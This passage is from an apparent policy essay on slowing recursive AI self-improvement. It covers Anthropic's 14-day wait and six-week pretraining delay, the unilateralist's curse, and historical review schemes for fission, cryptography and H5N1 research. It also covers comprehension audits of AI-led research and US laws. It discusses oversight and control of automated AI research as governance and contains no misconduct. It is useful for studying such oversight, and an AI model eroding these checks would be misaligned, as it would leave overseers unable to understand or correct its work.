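In November 2026 Anthropic accepted a small part of Howard's proposal. Its chief executive announced in an essay, Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. The company describes this as an experiment and a first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The policy resembles the first half of Howard's proposal, though only for two weeks at a time. It does not resemble the second half, because Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

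A waiting period limits the speed of self-improvement because each round needs the model from the round before. If a new model has to wait 14 days before it can help build the next, there can be at most 26 rounds a year. Amodei proposes that the law require a longer wait, which *AI: Dario's "Pacing 2.0"* (Parekh, 2026) gives as 60 to 90 days. That would allow about six rounds a year at 60 days and four at 90.

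Anthropic presented Mythos Preview in April, Mythos 5 in June, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November, or about one model every ten weeks. That pace would mean about five rounds a year, well below a limit of 26. A 90-day wait would be longer than the gap between models, so researchers would always be at least one model behind.

The 14-day wait still slows research. If each new model makes research 10% faster than the last, researchers lose 1.4 days of progress per model, or about a week over five models. The wait would matter more if new models came out more often. In an intelligence explosion with a new model every three weeks, researchers would have the newest one for only a third of the time. The wait also gives evaluators two weeks they could use to examine a model before it works on its successor.

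Critics found the two-week wait far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wrote that its inadequacy left him almost speechless. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. The six waits would total only 12 weeks, and research with older models would continue throughout. Anthropic also decides what counts as capability research. A project to make experiments cheaper could help both safety and capability, and outsiders cannot check how the company classifies it.

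### No use at all

The last option is not to use the tool, or not to build it. This prevents theft and any cycle of improvement inside the organization, but it also gives up every benefit, including help with safety research. Other people may build the same thing anyway, and the developer still knows how it works. Someone working alone can stop with little loss and easily keep it quiet. Stopping is much harder for a company with investors and thousands of staff, so companies usually stop for a limited time.

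*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

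The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the six-week training delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. The gap is plausible because other companies carry on training, and Anthropic continues its smaller experiments, so the model it starts in January can use ideas it didn't have in November. Amodei's description of the delay can also be right, because he was talking about how much it sets Anthropic back in the race, while the forecasters were estimating its effect on the world.

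In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the forecasters welcome the direction of Amodei's proposal but want it to go much further. They argue that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. American companies aren't that far ahead of Chinese ones, so such a long slowdown would probably require an international agreement. The forecasters would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

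An estimate in days also leaves out what Anthropic does with the six weeks. If it improves security in that time and this prevents a theft of the weights, the delay will have achieved much more than the forecast suggests, because a thief could run the model without any filter or waiting period.

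## Having the decision checked by others

Anthropic alone decided how long to delay its next model, and most developers of programming tools also decide alone whether to publish. Nobody else can catch their mistakes, which become more likely as more people face the same choice. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that the risk grows this way even if everyone wants what is best for the world. When any one of several groups can release something, the group with the most favourable estimate of its value decides for all of them.

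### The most optimistic group decides

Suppose ten groups have built similar tools whose release would do more harm than good, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging release safe. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one releases its tool is about 65%. If one group decides never to release its tool, the chance of a release only drops to 61%.

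Bostrom and colleagues use a slightly richer model, in which each group's estimate of a release's value is the true value plus a random error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. If the true value is −1, a single group has a 16% chance of mistaking the release for a good one. Even if no group is selfish or biased, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50% with four groups and 82% with ten.

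Developers read the same papers and use the same benchmarks, so their errors are not really independent. If all ten groups in the first example always made the same mistake, the risk would be 10%, so the real figure probably lies between 10% and 65%. A developer also rarely knows how many others are in the same position, since those who decide against a release usually tell nobody. If no similar tool is public, perhaps nobody has built one, or several people have and decided not to publish it.

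### Ways to lift the curse

The simplest remedy is for the groups to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This is awkward when the evidence itself is dangerous to share, and people who have heard the same arguments may still disagree.

A group can also correct its own estimate without talking to anyone. Its decision to release makes a difference only if every other group has held back, which would mean that it is the most optimistic of them all and has probably overestimated the benefits. It should therefore require a higher estimate before releasing. In the model, if good and bad releases are equally likely beforehand, each of four groups should release only if its estimate is above 1, instead of above 0. When all four do this, the chance that someone releases a tool with a true value of −1 falls from about 50% to 9%, while the chance for a tool with a true value of +1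 falls only from almost 100% to 94%. Nobody can measure the value of a programming tool this precisely, but a developer can still ask whether it would release the tool if it learned that everyone else who could had decided not to.

The third remedy is to let others decide, even if one privately disagrees, which the paper summarises as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, because there would be only one decision-maker, but it would not protect against that person's poor judgement. Following existing laws and customs or holding a majority vote is more practical. Where a vote is impossible, a developer can imagine one and release the tool only if most of the others would probably agree.

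It is not obvious who should vote. A vote limited to those able to release the tool leaves out people who judged such tools dangerous and never built one, which tilts the result towards release. It also leaves out everyone else the release would affect.

Giving every reviewer a veto makes it more likely that a useful tool will be withheld. If ten independent reviewers each have a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a useful tool and any of them can block it, they will block it 65% of the time. Conjecture's rule that all project members must agree before a secret project becomes more open carries this risk. A majority vote reduces the chance of both wrongly withholding a tool and wrongly releasing one. With three independent reviewers who are each wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, while letting any one of them veto would block a harmless tool 27% of the time.

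Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that much progress has come from people who defied their peers, which counts against their own advice. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. They reply that people may remember the successes of defiance better than the failures, and that a vote including the public might have favoured Ellsberg. They add that defiance may have been useful when scholars were too deferential, whereas science now rewards originality. That reward is strong in AI, where a popular open-source tool can make its developer's career.

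### Fission research in 1939 and 1940

Early in 1939, physicists learned that uranium atoms can split. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared that each split would release neutrons that split more atoms, a chain reaction that might make a bomb possible. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep such results among themselves. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs what happened from their letters and telegrams.

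Enrico Fermi first responded to the idea with "Nuts!", but in March he agreed to delay a paper because his colleagues wanted to. Szilard and his friends then won over leading British physicists, a laboratory in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly all important American physics papers. Under their plan, physicists would submit papers as usual, to establish who made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them.

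Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to withhold its estimate of how many neutrons splitting uranium releases. It had already published the finding that neutrons are released. Joliot believed in open science, and the team needed recognition to raise money for nuclear power research. It also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as it knew, only two refugees were promoting. A mistaken press report had even suggested that an American group had announced its main result first. *Nature* printed the estimate on April 22, and it prompted government-supported research in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union.

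One team's refusal was enough to defeat the plan, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. But the French expected others to publish anyway, in which case holding back would have gained nothing and lost them the credit, so their refusal did not simply reflect greater optimism about the effects of publishing. Weart thinks they might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi or another famous physicist had written to them about it.

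A second attempt, in 1940, largely worked. Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs so few neutrons that it could be used in a reactor. German scientists later got this measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never got enough of. Louis Turner of Princeton delayed a paper that described the easiest route to a bomb, though he didn't realize that it did. But in June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of that route because they had not seen its connection with fission.

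The protests over their paper helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a review committee. Journal editors agreed to send it papers on fission. The committee let harmless papers through and held back the rest, which Breit expected to publish later with their original dates. Within a few weeks it controlled all American publication on fission, without help from the government.

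Germany was defeating France at the time, which persuaded physicists who would have rejected such a scheme months earlier. The committee also succeeded because a bomb required several discoveries, so it was still worth keeping the findings of 1940 secret after the leak of 1939. Similarly, it can still be worth withholding a tool's data after its method is public.

### Cryptography and voluntary review

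The National Security Agency breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. In 1977 one of its employees, apparently acting on his own, warned an engineering society that some papers on cryptography, the science of codes, might violate arms-export law. The researchers presented them anyway. According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), the agency's director, Bobby Inman, then sought a law to restrict such research, but the proposal had no chance in Congress. Diffie and Landau (2002) add that the agency also hoped a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal restraints.

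The committee recommended a voluntary trial instead. Authors could send a manuscript to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal, and the agency could ask for changes, cuts or a delay. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody had to take part or follow the advice. George Davida, a computer scientist whose encryption device the government had briefly placed under a secrecy order, was the only committee member to object. He feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

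Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reports that the NSA had handled about 46 papers by then, found a problem with only two, and resolved both with the authors. The system suited cryptography, an unusual field with a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA also had its own experts, because it used cryptography every day. Even so, it worried that a paper with a radical breakthrough might slip through.

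Corrigan-Gibbs describes how the NSA's experts missed the significance of a grant application from Ron Rivest. The agency approved it, and Rivest used the money to help develop RSA, an encryption method that later protected most encrypted internet traffic. According to an internal history, the application was so general that the agency "did not spot the threat". A reviewer of an AI programming tool might also fail to see from an early description what the tool could lead to.

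One person could also defeat the system. In Markoff (1989), *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*, Xerox officials say that the NSA asked the company not to publish a paper on fast encryption, although the agency said it had no record of reviewing it. The author had sent the paper out for comment, and one recipient passed it to John Gilmore, a computer consultant, who sent it to more than 8,000 sites around the world. Gilmore faced no criminal charges. The NSA said at the time that it approved about 93% of the papers it received.

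Accounts differ on whether the review system ended. Inman recalled that it lasted a decade and then "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. But the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes it as still in effect, with few requests for changes and no apparent lasting harm to research. Both could be right if the NSA still accepted papers but fewer people sent them.

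Inman later changed his mind about the danger. Foreign governments and companies had adopted the new methods more slowly than he had feared, and weak encryption had made it easier to steal American secrets. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that he would now want to know how quickly researchers could make good encryption available. An agency that intercepts messages can easily see how encryption harms its work but may overlook what everyone else gains. The researchers were not neutral either. Martin Hellman, one of their main figures, admitted that he had followed his ego instead of asking what was right. A developer choosing reviewers for a tool should therefore look for people with different interests as well as expertise.

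### The bird flu papers

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States changed the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study how flu spreads among people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which could only give advice, whether *Science* and *Nature* should publish the results. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board voted unanimously in December that the journals should leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments.

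Three months later the board reversed its decision. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data and methods after further corrections. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives three main reasons:

- The authors' clarifications suggested that the altered viruses were not both highly lethal and able to spread through the air.
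- New evidence suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains.
- Withholding the details could damage the international cooperation needed to prepare for a pandemic.

The six dissenters had the same evidence and concluded that Fouchier's paper would allow misuse in the near term. They also doubted that health officials could make much use of the data soon, because existing surveillance could not detect such a virus before it had spread.

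There was also a practical reason. Board member Ken Berns says in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international way to get the missing details to the people who needed them, and that no agency was willing to take on the job. A developer who plans to share a tool only with safety researchers should therefore work out who will approve the researchers and how they will get access before announcing the plan.

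When American officials accepted the board's advice to publish, the Dutch government was still using export-control law to stop Fouchier from submitting his revised paper, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012).

The delay was useful because it gave the researchers time to explain their results and the board time to reconsider. But the board complained that it had come in too late, and said reviewers should look for such risks early in a project rather than when a manuscript is ready.

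### US rules for dangerous biology

*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) traces the rules that followed. A March 2012 policy called for closer review of federally funded projects that involved one of 15 listed pathogens or toxins and were likely to have one of seven effects, such as making the agent spread more easily. If the researchers could not reduce the risks enough, the government could refuse to fund the work.

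In 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services added stricter rules for H5N1 research. To reduce conflicts of interest, officials above the funding agency had to review certain projects. Each project had to meet seven criteria, including that there was no safer way to answer the same question and that the virus could arise naturally. Epstein calls this last requirement the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important. If a pathogen would almost certainly never exist outside the laboratory, research on how to fight it brings little benefit, and the research is the main danger.

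After accidents at federal laboratories in 2014, the government paused funding for some experiments on the viruses that cause flu, SARS and MERS until it issued a broader policy in 2017. A May 2024 policy combined the rules for dual-use research with those for pathogens that might cause a pandemic, but it left out the "No Blue Sky" principle. Like the earlier policies, it covered only government-funded research. Extending it to private research would have required new regulations or a new law.

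On May 5, 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order halting federal funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, and also called for a strategy to cover research done without federal money. That deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy. A moratorium can last longer than planned if nobody finishes the rules meant to end it, and any pause in AI research would carry the same risk.

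### What carries over to AI programming tools

In all three cases, a small number of people could have released the hazardous information. Breit could write to the editors of the main journals, and the NSA could get to know most cryptographers. The leading AI companies are also few and well known. But thousands of people can build a small programming tool with a coding agent and post it online without asking an editor.

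The earlier reviewers also knew which dangers to look for, such as whether a paper might help someone build a bomb, break a code or make a virus spread. The biology rules could therefore list agents and effects, so a researcher can find out fairly quickly whether a project needs review. With an AI programming tool, the danger is that many ordinary improvements speed up AI research as a whole. A list of suspicious features would cover far too many tools, because nearly every useful one saves time or computing power. A measured effect, such as halving the computing power needed for a training experiment, would be a better trigger for review, though somebody would have to measure it before the release.

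The American government had influence over much of the research in biology and cryptography because it funded that research. Private companies pay for most work on the strongest AI systems, and a hobbyist may need only a subscription to a language model, so refusing grants would hardly affect companies or hobbyists. Cloud companies and code-hosting websites could impose their own conditions, but a developer can often move to another provider.

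A rough equivalent of the "No Blue Sky" principle applies to hazardous tools. Some developers justify building one by saying that safety researchers need to study it before others build the same thing. This is a good reason if others are close to building it, but if nobody else is likely to, the project itself creates the danger.

Unlike the NSABB, AI developers can let selected people use a tool through a service without giving them the code. Another idea, suggested by Breit's committee, is to protect the credit of researchers who wait. A developer can publish a cryptographic hash, which is a short code computed from a file. The hash reveals nothing useful about the file but lets the developer prove later that the file existed when the hash was published. Szilard wanted to go further and pay young physicists to withhold their results, since they had not yet established their reputations.

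### Who can check a decision now

A developer working alone can start by asking three trusted colleagues. At least one should be sceptical of the tool, and at least one should have nothing to gain from its release. The colleagues should write down their judgements separately before discussing them, because the first person to speak can influence the others and make their errors less independent. The developer should also agree beforehand to follow the majority. Otherwise they may keep asking people until enough say yes, which brings back the unilateralist's curse. Reviewers can often judge the risk from a description and test results, so they don't all need the code.

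Conferences offer a more formal but limited check. At some large AI conferences, reviewers can flag a paper for separate ethics review. This happens after the work is finished, often when the paper and code are already online. Organizers may also not see faster AI progress as an ethical problem. The magazine Foom reported on a workshop on recursive self-improvement planned for April 2026 at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference. The workshop's organizers expected over 500 people, and their proposal included little about safety. Mingchen Zhuge, one of the organizers, agreed that the emphasis on safety could be clearer but thought the field was at an early stage. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, called it "unconscionable" that such research was going ahead at all.

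Outside evaluators such as METR can examine a tool more thoroughly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes AEF-1, a voluntary standard that lets evaluators show that they had enough independence, access and freedom to report their findings. AEF-1 does not require access to the underlying code or to the people who built the system. A separate proposal defines four levels of assurance, and from the second level up, auditors would spend months inside a company. An evaluator is unlikely to put that much work into a hobbyist's tool.

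In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, meaning it completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to check whether people still understand what they approve. An independent auditor picks a piece of work and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI, as in an oral exam. They must understand its design, behaviour and results, but they don't have to explain things about neural networks that nobody in the industry understands. If they fail, they stop work on that part until they can explain it, and repeated failures can halt a team's releases. The audits don't measure whether a tool is dangerous, and a team can fully understand a tool that is.

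If an agent wrote most of the tool, a colleague can pick one important function and ask the developer what it does, how it might fail and what it would allow other people to do. A developer who can't answer does not know enough to judge the release. A small team can try this check in an hour.

Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models from leading companies, mostly under voluntary agreements. They can use classified information and security experts that a private evaluator may lack. But they don't approve ordinary software releases, and a small developer who writes to one may get no useful reply. A reply is more likely if the developer has a specific, measured result that could matter to national security.

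### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, which would take a single H100 chip roughly 8,000 years. The strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the act requires developers above the same revenue limit to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

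Neither law requires a developer to ask permission before releasing a programming tool. Chan and colleagues also think reporting rules like these are inadequate for the automation of AI research, because they either cover internal use poorly or don't specify which figures companies must report. A company could therefore comply without revealing how much its tools have sped up its research. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring standard reports, outside tests before a company uses a new model internally, and auditors who work inside companies, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants. They warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow every company except one it favours.

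The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that it would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block dangerous models and require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Because the bill is about frontier AI, it would probably not apply to someone who publishes a scaffold for another company's model, though that company might respond by restricting what such scaffolds can do.

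*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason magazine, November 2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in September to outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act would therefore not cover a small open-source tool, and the SAFE AI Act probably would not. Casar's narrower ban might, depending on how Congress defined recursive self-improvement. A definition based on computing power would apply to almost no one except large companies. One based on what a system does could cover any agent that rewrites its own code, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, even one running on a home computer.

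Such a ban would be hard to enforce against published code, and American courts might see it as a restriction on free speech. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although its staff had used public sources. The court lifted the order after a newspaper published similar information, according to the National Research Council.
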